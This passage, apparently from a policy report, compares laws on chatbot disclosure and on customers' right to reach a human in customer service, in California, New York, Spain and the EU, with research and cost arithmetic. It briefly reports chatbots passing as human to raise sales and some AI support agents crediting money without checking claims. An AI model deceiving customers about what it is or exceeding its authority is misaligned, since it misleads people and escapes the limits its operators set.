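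Commissioner Samuel Levine said that the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would get a transition period. His department's recent rule on canceling subscriptions gives a rough idea of the timing. National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026) reports that the department gave notice of that rule on March 25, adopted it largely unchanged on July 10 and put it into effect on October 1. At the same pace, the department would adopt the customer service rule in early February 2027 and put it into effect in late April. This estimate rests on only one precedent, and a rule that affects nearly every company with a phone menu may attract more objections than one about subscriptions.

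The city calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country, and Levine hopes others will copy it. A California law may take effect first, however. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the law, which starts on January 1 and requires businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. In Europe, the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act has also raised the question of access to a person.

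### Laws on saying that a machine is answering

The EU has a separate law on disclosure, Article 50 of the AI Act, whose notice requirement for chatbots has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

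The article puts this duty on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. A shop that rents a chatbot under the vendor's brand is normally only a "deployer", and the vendor has to build in the notice. A shop that commissions "Emma" and uses it under its own name may be the provider. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so most phone menus and many scripted chatbots fall outside it. New York's rule would cover both.

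American law is patchier. Sundaram cites a Future of Privacy Forum count of more than 120 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states. The laws that have passed mostly cover safety, particularly for children, and disclosure that a bot isn't human. Some don't concern customer service at all. New York State's law on AI companions, for example, targets systems that simulate intimate, sustained relationships and "go beyond simple customer service chatbots", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York’s SFY 2025-26 Budget*. California, Utah and Maine have rules that can apply to commercial bots.

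| Rule | What triggers the notice | Does it cover an ordinary phone menu? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Any direct interaction with an AI system, unless the AI is obvious | Usually not |
| California's bot law (in force since 2019) | Using a bot online with intent to mislead people about what it is, in order to deceive them and promote a sale or sway a vote | No |
| Utah's AI law (2024, amended in 2025) | A clear request from the customer to know whether she is dealing with AI | No |
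| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Using a chatbot or similar technology in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Only if it could pass for a person |
| New York City's proposal | Any automated system, at the start | Yes |

The three state laws would do little for a customer wrongly charged a $35 fee. California's covers bots that deceive people to promote a sale, so it wouldn't apply to a bot that refuses a refund. Utah's requires an ordinary business to disclose the bot only if the customer asks, which doesn't help someone who assumes "Emma" is a person. Utah does require disclosure without a request in some sensitive conversations with licensed professionals. Maine's law is the most useful of the three because it depends on what a reasonable consumer would believe, and a company can satisfy it with a conspicuous notice.

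The Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to disclose that they are using automation and to offer a transfer to a human on request (Contact Center Pipeline, 2026). They would also have to disclose where their human representatives are located.

### What disclosure does to customers

Companies have a reason not to disclose their bots, and the classic evidence comes from sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from a chatbot, a proficient employee or an inexperienced one. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as the proficient employees and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

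Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the calls were highly structured. Disclosure hurt sales less when it came later in the call or when customers had experience with AI. Disclosing after the conversation has begun is therefore best for the seller, but it is too late under Article 50 and New York's proposal.

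The 79.7% does not apply directly to customer service. The company had phoned these people with an offer, and they could say no and lose only the offer. A customer with a broken kettle contacts the shop herself because she wants something from it, so hanging up would hurt her more than the shop. The technology also dated from 2019, when far fewer people had talked to a capable machine.

Experiments set in customer service give a more mixed result. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *Trust Me, I'm a Bot*, asked people to imagine service conversations. Disclosure reduced customers' trust when the service mattered a great deal to them, which made them less willing to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more willing to stay, perhaps because people forgive a machine for a limitation they would hold against a person. If these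 findings hold outside imagined scenarios, companies with bad chatbots have the most to gain from labeling them.

People may also dislike a bot because of what they infer about the company. In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (2023), Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues found that customers rated bots lower than humans who provided identical service, and assumed that the company was cutting costs at their expense. The difference disappeared when the company shared the savings through a discount, and it reversed when the bot was clearly better than a person. Ma and Deng's finding that people complain more when a company emphasizes its AI is consistent with this.

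Some customers are glad to know that a machine is answering. Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024), in *Avoiding Embarrassment Online*, studied embarrassing purchases. When it was unclear who was answering, embarrassed customers tended to assume it was a human. They responded better to a clearly identified chatbot than to a person. Sales figures for loans would not show how disclosure benefits someone asking about a hair loss treatment.

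These studies mostly measure what the company gains or loses. A fall in sales or ratings doesn't mean disclosure was bad for customers, since some of the people who turned down a loan may have been better off without it. The results suggest that sellers won't disclose voluntarily, at least where their bots can pass as people, which is a fairly strong argument for requiring disclosure.

### When there is no alternative

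Telling customers that a machine is answering helps them most when they can also reach a person. Suppose a customer has an unusual problem and guesses that a chatbot has a 10% chance of solving it in a 10-minute conversation. If she knows from the start that it is a machine, and there is a button to reach a person, she can press it and will usually save the 10 minutes. Without the button, the disclosure saves her no time, because the chatbot is still her only chance of getting help.

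Even then, a notice is of some use to her. She can stick to short, standard phrases that older systems recognize, save the transcript, and check that a promised refund has arrived instead of relying on the message from "Emma". If she later complains to a regulator, she can correctly say that software answered her. If she has a choice of companies, she can go elsewhere next time.

Telling customers that a machine is answering doesn't get a disputed fee removed. The notice could help more if it also stated how to reach a person, how long that would take and what the software has no authority to do. A customer who reads at the outset that the chatbot can't reverse fees above $20 won't spend half an hour arguing with it about a $35 fee. Article 50 requires none of these details. New York's proposal would cover the route to a person and the expected wait. Even customers who never use that route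 may benefit from knowing about it. CX Foundation cites a 2025 study in which just knowing that a human representative was available reduced customers' anxiety, though the site has a professional interest in human service.

A public comment on New York's rule, described by Brinsa, shows how little it can help to tell callers that a machine is answering. The anonymous commenter had missed a call from a pharmacy about a prescription. When they called back, they spent over four minutes shouting at the pharmacy's AI phone line just to leave a message with details that its own staff had requested. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, they could only go there in person or give up on the prescription. The commenter already knew that a machine was answering, and asked for a voicemail box rather than a person.

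## Laws that give a right to a human

Four laws now give some customers a right to a human, meaning that a company must connect them to a person. They are AB 1609, which covers large companies in California; the California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025); Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025); and an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance. They differ in who holds the right, which companies owe it, what triggers it, how quickly and through which channel the company must provide a person, what that person must be able to do, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

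| | California AB 1609 | California AB 578 | Spain | EU financial services rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Californians, judged by account address | Customers of food delivery platforms | Consumers who bought something, signed up or got a personal offer | Consumers buying a financial service at a distance |
| Who owes it | Companies with more than $500 million in revenue | All food delivery platforms | Basic services of any size, other companies above a size limit | Sellers that use online tools such as chatbots |
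| Trigger | A request | Software can't solve the problem | A request, at any point | A request; after signing, only "in justified cases" |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | "Promptly" | Three minutes for 95% of requests | None |
| Channel | Those the company already uses | Not specified | Phone and electronic | Not specified |
| What the person must do | Provide customer service | Address the concern | Answer in real time, with a supervisor on request | Explain the contract |
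| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | Under the unfair competition law | Under general consumer law | Set by each country |
| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors | Public prosecutors, and customers who lost money | Consumer authorities, or financial supervisors | National authorities |
| Applies from | Jan. 1, 2027 | Jan. 1, 2026 | Dec. 28, 2026, after a year to adapt | June 19, 2026 |

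### What AB 1609 requires

California's governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and has no exemption for banks. From January 1, a bank of that size must give a California customer wrongly charged a $35 fee a way to reach a person. The law covers only services that customers pay for, so the bank might argue that a card with no annual fee is free, though the $35 charge would weaken that argument. A national bank could also argue that federal banking law overrides the state law.

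The customer must live in California, as determined by the address on her account. This works badly for people who have no account, such as the person who told the CFPB that a debt collector's chat kept prompting for a login. A company could say that such a person isn't a customer, even though the statute defines customer service to include help for prospective customers.

Under the bill, titled "Customer service chatbots", a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human representative during its regular business hours on every platform where it provides customer service. A menu option or a commonly understood spoken command is enough. This duty applies whether or not the company uses a chatbot, so a company whose only automated system is an old phone menu must also comply.

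Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific time, within one business day, when a person will call or connect with her. The company appears to be free to choose between these, so a customer who asks at 4 p.m. on a Friday could get an appointment for Monday afternoon. Pharmacies may instead return the call within one business hour. After a person has answered, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

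These limits don't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail. A company also doesn't have to open a new channel. If it already has a phone line and sells online, it must post the number clearly on its website. If it had no phone service on January 1, 2027, it doesn't need to start one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way.

In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) analyzed a version of the bill that set the cutoff at January 1, 2026, a date already past. The final text moved the cutoff to January 1, 2027, three months after the governor's signature, so a company could close its phone line in late 2026 and still qualify. The wording may also imply that a company with a phone line on the new cutoff date has to keep it, but the statute doesn't state this.

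AB 1609 also goes further than California's older bot law, which covers only conversations about sales and votes. It bars large companies from representing a customer service chatbot as human in any conversation. If a reasonable person would likely think the chatbot is human, the company must also display a clear notice. A chatbot called "Emma" would need the notice even if it only handled refund requests. These rules cover only AI that gives humanlike replies, so they don't apply to traditional phone menus.

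### What a good faith effort means

The time limits are less strict than they appear, because the statute says a company has made a good faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. The test therefore depends mostly on how the company planned its service and only indirectly on how long customers waited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a company that meets this test as insulated from liability.

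Suppose a company plans its staffing so that 95% of customers who ask for a person get one within 15 minutes. If it misjudges demand one month and manages only 70%, it has probably still complied. If the figure stays at 70% for a year and the company hires nobody, a prosecutor could argue that its standards were no longer designed to meet the limit. The company would reply that hiring more staff wasn't commercially reasonable. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give cost, and the statute sets no figure to guide them.

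A company breaks the law, whatever its intentions, if it offers no way to ask for a person, hides its phone number or passes its chatbot off as human. These breaches are also the easiest to prove, since a prosecutor can find them by visiting the company's website. Proving a breach of the 15-minute rule would require the company's queue records and staffing plans.

The statute also excuses companies for unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control and for emergencies, including IT and telecommunications outages. Customers especially need a person during an outage, but the company may be unable to connect them to one.

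### Who is exempt

AB 1609 leaves out four kinds of service or communication:

- phone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules
- lines that a company keeps for its employees or for other businesses
- hospitals' communications about health care, including billing and insurance
- consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile credit reports

The last exemption is the most striking, since most complaints to the CFPB are about credit reports. Federal law requires the nationwide credit reporting agencies to include, with the written file disclosures they send, a toll-free number where people can reach staff during normal business hours. But it sets no limit on hold times, so a caller can wait far longer than AB 1609 would allow.

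Earlier in the year, the hospital exemption covered only nonprofit general hospitals, but the final version also covers for-profit and psychiatric hospitals. A patient disputing a bill from one of these hospitals has no right under this law to reach a person in the billing office.

### Penalties and private suits

Only a public prosecutor can sue to enforce AB 1609. The maximum civil penalty is $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. As with New York City's proposal, the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which the statute doesn't define. If 1,500 customers couldn't reach a person and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be almost $15 million. If the whole failure counted as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

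The statute "does not establish a private right of action", but some private suits may still be possible. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who lost money or property through an unlawful business practice sue for restitution or a court order to stop it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) notes that this law makes any practice prohibited by another law separate grounds for a suit. California courts have allowed such claims even where the other law gave customers no right to sue. AB 1609 also leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

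A customer who never got her $35 back because she couldn't reach anyone might therefore have a claim, though she would have to show that the breach caused the loss. A customer who got the money back after three hours on hold probably wouldn't have a claim, because she lost only time. No court has ruled on this, and companies would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to prosecutors.

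### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill was originally much stricter. In January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) promised a live representative within five minutes of a request, by phone or online chat. The first detailed draft, from March, included that requirement.

| | March 2026 draft | Final law |
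|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest total hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Force of these limits | Binding | Good faith effort |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The company's usual service hours |
| Phone line | Compulsory for companies that sell online | Only if the company already has one |
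| Attorney General may write detailed rules | Yes | No |
| Fine | Up to $10,000 per violation, but only for a pattern or practice | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |
| Private right to sue | None | None |

Most of the changes that softened the bill came in amendments on April 14. These tripled the time limit and added the good faith wording, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said significantly reduced the compliance burden. They also dropped the compulsory phone line, to which business groups had objected strongly. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition letter dated May 4, still opposed the bill because of its costs and its effect on the quality of service. By late June the first fine had fallen to $5,000 and the Attorney General had lost the power to write rules.

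Zbur told a reporter that lobbyists had at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*. He settled on 15 minutes, arguing that someone who calls during her lunch hour should be able to finish before it ends. The appointment option undercuts this aim because the final version allows a full business day, so the caller may have to wait until the next day. An earlier version would generally have required an appointment within an hour of the request, or within an hour of opening the next business day.

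The final law also omits two choices that the April version gave the customer: whether to wait or make an appointment, and whether to communicate by text, email or phone. It doesn't require the company to estimate the wait, as the April version did and New York City's proposal would.

Some of the changes favored consumers. The March draft applied only to companies that used a customer service chatbot, so a company could have avoided it by using only a phone menu. The draft also penalized only a "pattern or practice" of violations, while the final law penalizes even a single violation. But these changes help consumers less than they would have under the March draft, because a company accused of slow service can now cite its good faith as a defense.

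Suppliers are already preparing for these laws. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI customer service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Companies that use Zendesk therefore avoid that fee when they escalate a case, but they still have to pay the person who handles it.

### AB 578 and food delivery

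AB 578 is narrower and in some ways stronger. It applies to platforms of any revenue that take orders for several restaurants and arrange delivery. They must provide a clear and conspicuous feature that lets a customer contact a natural person. Software may handle a complaint first, but if it can't address the concern, the platform must ensure that the customer can "promptly" connect with a person.

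The right to a human therefore depends on the software failing, and the law doesn't say who decides whether it has failed. If a chatbot offers a $5 credit for a $40 meal that never arrived, the platform might consider the matter addressed when the customer doesn't. Under AB 1609, she could simply ask for a person, but only if the company is large enough for that law to cover. The word "promptly" is also vaguer than AB 1609's 15 minutes, though this law has the advantage of not including a good faith defense.

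Unlike the other laws, AB 578 also covers refunds. A platform must refund the full price, including taxes, fees and the tip, if the order doesn't arrive or is the wrong one. For a partial order, it may charge only for what arrived. The customer can ask for the refund to go to her original payment method, and as Tasting Table's *California Cracks Down On Food Delivery Apps In 2026* notes, platforms can no longer give app credits instead of a refund. A platform may refuse a full refund if it determines that the customer was responsible for the failed delivery or finds evidence that the request may be fraudulent.

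AB 578 has no penalty clause, but it amends the Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a violation of that act is an unfair business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Prosecutors can therefore seek penalties, and a customer who paid for a missing meal has a clear loss to support her own claim. Few people will go to court over $40, but the possibility of many such claims gives a platform a reason to pay.

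### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain's law took effect on December 28, 2025, but its binding clause gives companies twelve months to adapt. The preamble still mentions six. *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) gives December 28, 2026 as the end of the period.

Spain's law covers far more companies than AB 1609. It applies to water, gas and electricity suppliers, postal services and most passenger transport companies, whatever their size. It also applies to other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they or their group met any one of three thresholds in the previous year: at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Foreign companies that sell in Spain count too.

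The definition of a customer is also wider and includes people whom a company signed up without their consent and people still billed for a service they canceled or never bought. Anyone who denies owing such a debt has the same right to reach a human as other customers, whether or not they have an account.

Article 8 prohibits answering machines and similar tools as the only form of customer service. A company may use a chatbot, but the customer must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any point in the interaction. That person must answer in real time and give some form of identification. A company can't meet this duty by email alone, because it must also offer a phone service.

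The time limit is three minutes, but its wording is odd. Companies must guarantee that 95% of requests for a person are answered, "de media" (on average), in less than three minutes. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes "on average" to describe the 95%, so that over time 95 of every 100 customers would reach a person within three minutes. The phrase could also mean that the average wait among those 95 must be under three minutes. The difference can be large. Suppose that out of 100 customers:

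- 90 wait one minute
- 5 wait 30 minutes
- 5 wait even longer

Under Clifford Chance's reading, the company fails because only 90% of callers got through in time. Under the other reading, the company leaves out the five longest waits and averages the rest, which gives (90 × 1 + 5 × 30) / 95, or about 2.5 minutes. It then passes, even though ten people waited half an hour or more. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, but a company facing a fine would surely argue for the second.

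The Spanish limit is stricter than California's. In Spain, companies can't substitute an appointment for the first conversation or cut a customer off because the wait has become too long. Their service hours must match their business hours. For an online seller, those are the hours when customers can place orders, so a covered shop that takes orders all night may need human representatives all night.

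Spain's law also requires the company to prove that it complied, whereas in California a prosecutor has to prove that the company didn't make a good faith effort. The Spanish law makes companies measure the quality of their service every year and have an accredited outside auditor check the figures. General consumer law, rather than this statute, sets the fines.

Telecommunications and finance follow their own rules first, and the general law fills the gaps. A telecommunications company may answer with automated systems but must eventually provide a person, though the customer has no right to a supervisor. According to the preamble, people can't file formal complaints with financial companies by phone because they have to supply details of the contract. A bank customer could therefore reach a person by phone and explain a wrong fee without having made a formal complaint.

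### Financial services across the EU

Directive 2023/2673, which EU countries have had to apply since June 19, 2026, added rules on financial services to the Consumer Rights Directive. Under the new Article 16d, a seller must explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated advice, she has a right to request and obtain human intervention before she signs. The person who responds must use the same language as the information she received about the contract.

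After a customer signs a contract, her right to a human under Article 16d continues only "in justified cases". If she doesn't understand how an investment she just bought works, she has a fairly good argument that her case is justified. Her argument is weaker if she disputes a fee two years later, because the article covers explaining contracts, not handling complaints. The article sets no time limit. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead. Consumer credit has such a law, so Article 16d may not help with a credit card.

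For most other purchases, EU law has no equivalent. In October 2024 the European Commission published a fitness check, an evaluation of whether three general consumer directives still worked online. It found gaps and legal uncertainty, including over manipulative design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and estimated the harm to consumers at €7.9 billion a year or more. None of the three directives gives customers a right to a human. The Consumer Rights Directive comes closest by requiring businesses to be reachable, but it doesn't mention contact with a person.

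The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and a companion directive on November 11, 2026. Customers can't rely on either yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on both, and they often change such proposals substantially. A rule on human contact would help customers most if it included a time limit and a right that clearly continues after the sale, both of which Article 16d lacks.

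### Attempts in the US Congress

The United States has no general federal right to reach a human in customer service. In August 2024 the Biden administration said the CFPB would begin work on a rule letting bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no such rule followed. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful.

The main bill is the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill from two senators. It would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a call center in the United States on request. Companies that move call center work abroad would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans. The bill is as much about jobs as about service, since a customer gains little from waiting for a representative in the United States when a skilled one abroad could solve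 the problem. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

### When the person can't grant the refund

Suppose the customer with the $35 fee asks for a person and gets one after four minutes. The representative checks the payment date and agrees that she paid on time. But he can reverse fees only up to $20, and nobody with a higher limit takes calls.

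A bank can comply with AB 1609 by connecting a customer to a person who has no authority to fix the problem. The statute defines a human representative only as a natural person who provides customer service or technical assistance. The customer can ask for someone more senior, and the limits on waiting would apply to that request, but the bank doesn't need to have such a person.

The representative's authority could affect many cases. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. In 50 cases the software misunderstood the problem, in 30 the customer is owed a refund larger than the software can approve, and in 20 the company rightly refused. A representative with the same limit as the software can solve 50 cases, while one with full authority can solve 80. Under AB 1609, all 100 cases count as successes with either representative if every customer gets through within 15 minutes.

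The Fair Credit Billing Act, an older federal law, may help this customer more than the new right. Under the act, a card company's failure to credit a payment properly is a billing error. If she reports it in writing within 60 days of the statement, the company must investigate and either correct the error or explain why it disagrees, within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. A phone call generally doesn't trigger these duties, so the representative with the $20 limit may help her most by telling her where to write.

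Spain's law handles the same problem better, at least outside banking. If an electricity company wrongly adds €35 to a bill, a customer who is unhappy with the first representative can ask for a human supervisor or a quality department during the same call. If nobody is free within three minutes, the company may call her back, but must do so the same working day. If the supervisor refuses to remove the charge, the company must answer her complaint within five days, respond to every point she raised, give precise reasons and tell her which outside bodies can hear the dispute. If it gives its reasons by phone and she agrees to be recorded, it must record the call. It can't cut off her electricity over the disputed charge while the complaint is open. The law doesn't guarantee that she will get the €35, but an outside body can check the company's reasons.

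Under the EU's financial services rule, a customer who is refused a refund of a €35 fee would get an explanation of the fee at best. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention, which lets them contest decisions made solely by automated means. But this right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a refused €35 refund would rarely qualify.

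AB 578 comes closest to solving the problem, because the customer's right to the money doesn't depend on what the representative has permission to do. If a $40 dinner never arrives, the platform owes the customer $40 plus the taxes, fees and tip, even if its internal limit is $20. The representative matters mainly when the platform suspects fraud or blames the customer, who then needs someone who can look at the driver's photo and see, for example, that it shows the house next door.

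## Arguments for and against a right to a human

A company can comply with AB 1609 by paying a human representative who has no power to help. Many people's dislike of chatbots is therefore not enough to justify the right to a human. The case for it combines three premises: some problems need judgment or authority that software lacks, customers can't judge a company's service before they buy, and companies gain when customers give up.

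### Judgment and authority

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote AB 1609, said his own phone calls inspired it. According to GovTech, he waited hours on a pharmacy's phone line about a basic prescription before going there in person, and a credit card company's chatbot "didn't understand" what he wanted. He accepted that chatbots can answer simple questions, such as when a business opens. His office put their limit at situations that require "judgment, flexibility, or empathy" (*Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*).

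One objection is that companies decide how much authority software has. If a chatbot can't refund a $35 fee, the bank has set its limit below $35 and could raise it. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, describes a randomized experiment in which an e-commerce platform let AI offer some customers part of their money back without a return. The experiment included nearly one million customers, and those who didn't get the offer had to ship the goods back.

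But companies often have good reasons to keep a low limit on how much an AI support agent can credit, since some agents credit money without checking the customer's claim. As long as the limit is low, someone else has to decide the cases above it.

A company can give an automated system a spending limit more easily than it can give it judgment. CalChamber (2026), which opposes the bill, gave a good example in April when it described a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead account holder and wants to transfer a pension. The company has to confirm the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and a grieving relative may give incomplete or confused information. CalChamber was arguing against short time limits, but the example also shows why a customer might need a person. Nobody can list all such cases in advance. A right that depends only on a request lets customers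 identify them, though some transfers will be unnecessary.

### What customers can't see before they buy

People choosing a credit card can compare interest rates, but the CFPB pointed out that they seldom learn how hard it is to reach a person until something goes wrong.

Opponents can reply that reputation gives companies a reason to offer human service without a legal requirement. If people want human service, a company can win customers by advertising it, and they do seem to want it. In an Ipsos survey cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 88% preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said that chatbots solved their problems effectively. Companies also correct their own mistakes. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* reports that the payments company Klarna replaced most of its human representatives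 with AI in 2024 and later brought people back.

However, customers who want a person may not be willing to wait long for one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than get an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, would wait more than five minutes. Many customers might therefore hang up well before California's 15 minutes are over.

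Reputation also works poorly for something a customer needs once every few years. A law could address this premise more directly by making companies publish audited waiting times, and customers who preferred cheap service without people could still choose it. But that wouldn't help people who can't choose the company they deal with, such as borrowers stuck with a mortgage servicer or anyone with a credit report. These people have the strongest claim to a right to a human, yet AB 1609 exempts the companies that compile credit reports.

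### What companies gain when customers give up

Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer a $35 fee, and a conversation with a human representative who can reverse it costs the bank $6. Helping her costs the bank $41. If she gives up, the bank saves the $41 but may lose her as a customer. If each customer's future business is worth $200 in profit, the bank profits from customers giving up as long as no more than about 20% of them leave.

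In its April letter, CalChamber wrote, "Businesses do not want dissatisfied customers," and added that many companies already offer callbacks to spare people long waits. Engineers at Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million users, similarly warn that a single poor interaction can make customers leave (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*).

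The example supports the objection when customers are valuable and free to leave. If each customer would bring in $1,000 of future profit, the bank loses money if as few as 5% leave. But the objection fails for a customer who can't leave, or whose future business is worth less than the fee.

The total loss to customers from automated service is unclear. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee cited an estimate that Americans lose $165 billion a year in time and money to the "annoyance economy", but didn't separate the share caused by automated service. It also cited a survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, which suggests most saw some.

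Even if the premise is true, it doesn't by itself justify a right to a human, because a company that profits when customers give up can also train its human representatives to stall.

### A duty to solve the problem instead

If the problem is that companies leave customers' issues unresolved, the law could require companies to resolve them and let them choose how. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment on the March draft of AB 1609, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation proposed a standard based on whether consumers get their issues resolved effectively. The legislature listed the foundation as having concerns about the bill rather than as an opponent.

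Requiring companies to give customers access to an agent that can fix the problem, whether human or software, has advantages. Software that reverses a mistaken $35 fee in two minutes would comply, while a human representative who agrees the fee is wrong but can't reverse it would not. The standard would also stay relevant as software improves.

The difficulty is deciding whether a problem has been resolved. A customer may insist that her problem remains even when the company was right to refuse her request, and a company may count every closed chat as a success, as in the containment rate. A regulator would have to examine the merits of many individual cases to judge resolution, but it can check whether a company offers a human agent just by calling.

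Reason Foundation also criticized the draft because it didn't require companies to record response times, so the Attorney General would have had to prove violations from consumer complaints alone. The final text of AB 1609 doesn't require this either. But enforcing the foundation's own proposal, a duty to solve problems, would take even more data than enforcing a time limit, so the criticism applies at least as strongly to that proposal.

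In June, CalChamber (2026) asked for a compromise that would require access to a person only if the chatbot couldn't address the customer's concern. That would reduce calls from people who hadn't tried the software but, like AB 578, it wouldn't settle who decides that the software has failed. Lawmakers can also require both a person on request and a deadline for correcting a wrong charge.

### What a 15-minute limit costs

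Reason Foundation objected mainly that a fixed response time ignores swings in demand. Companies use chatbots partly to absorb those swings, and without chatbots they need more staff.

Suppose 100 human representatives can each handle 6 cases an hour, for a total of 600. Demand jumps from 600 to 900 cases an hour for two hours. The queue grows by 300 an hour and reaches 600, so the last customer of the rush waits an hour. If demand then returns to 600, the staff never catch up, and every later customer also waits an hour.

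To keep the longest wait to 15 minutes, the company needs enough capacity, c, that the queue at the end of the rush takes at most a quarter of an hour to clear:

2 × (900 − c) / c ≤ 0.25, so c ≥ 800 cases an hour

That takes 134 people, since 133 can handle only 798. The average wait during the rush falls from 30 minutes to about 7, which saves the 1,800 customers about 685 hours in total.

Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on how predictable the rush is. At $6 a case, each representative costs $36 an hour.

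| When the 34 extra people work | Cost | Cost per customer hour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only during the rush and the 15 minutes after it | About $2,750 | About $4 |
| A full 10-hour shift, with one rush a day | $12,240 | About $18 |
| Five full shifts, with one rush a week | $61,200 | About $89 |

The extra staff are well worth their cost in the first case but very hard to justify in the last. Reason Foundation's objection is therefore strong for companies with unpredictable demand. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association raised the same problem for its members, whose call volumes often follow product cycles and supply disruptions.

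Allowing appointments within one business day removes most of this cost. With its original 100 people, the company can serve 1,200 customers during the rush, keep another 150 in a 15-minute queue, and give the remaining 450 appointments. Handling those 450 cases the next day takes 75 hours of work, which requires about eight extra people for one 10-hour shift, or none if the existing staff have enough quiet time.

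The option doesn't let a company stay short of staff indefinitely, at least if customers keep their appointments. If demand were always 700 cases an hour, the company would fall behind by 1,000 cases in each 10-hour day. After six days the backlog would fill a whole day, and the company could no longer offer a time within one business day.

But a quarter of the customers in the rush now wait until the next day. That delay is a nuisance for someone wrongly charged a $35 fee, but an appointment the next day is nearly useless to a family locked out of its home or a customer with hackers emptying their account. AB 1609 doesn't require companies to put urgent cases first. Doing so would preserve much of the benefit at little extra cost, and CalChamber itself wanted companies to be free to rank calls by urgency.

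CalChamber's cost estimates are hard to use. In April it warned that companies might each need several hundred more call center workers, that some businesses might fail, and that others would lay off staff or raise prices. If 300 workers cost $50,000 each, the total would be $15 million, or 3% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, which would be a serious burden if its profit margins were thin. However, CalChamber based its staffing estimate on service from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day, which lawmakers later dropped. In its June letter, CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times, but gave no figure. Ten days later, the bill contained the appointment option.

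Business groups also argued that time limits make staff rush. This is plausible, since the representatives in the Alibaba trial did better work when they handled fewer chats at once. The statute limits waiting time rather than conversation length, but an understaffed company can shorten conversations to reduce the queue.

Internet Works, a lobby group for midsize online companies, feared that companies would replace chatbots with static help pages to avoid the duty. That would no longer work, because the final law covers large companies whether or not they use a chatbot.

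### The union's interest

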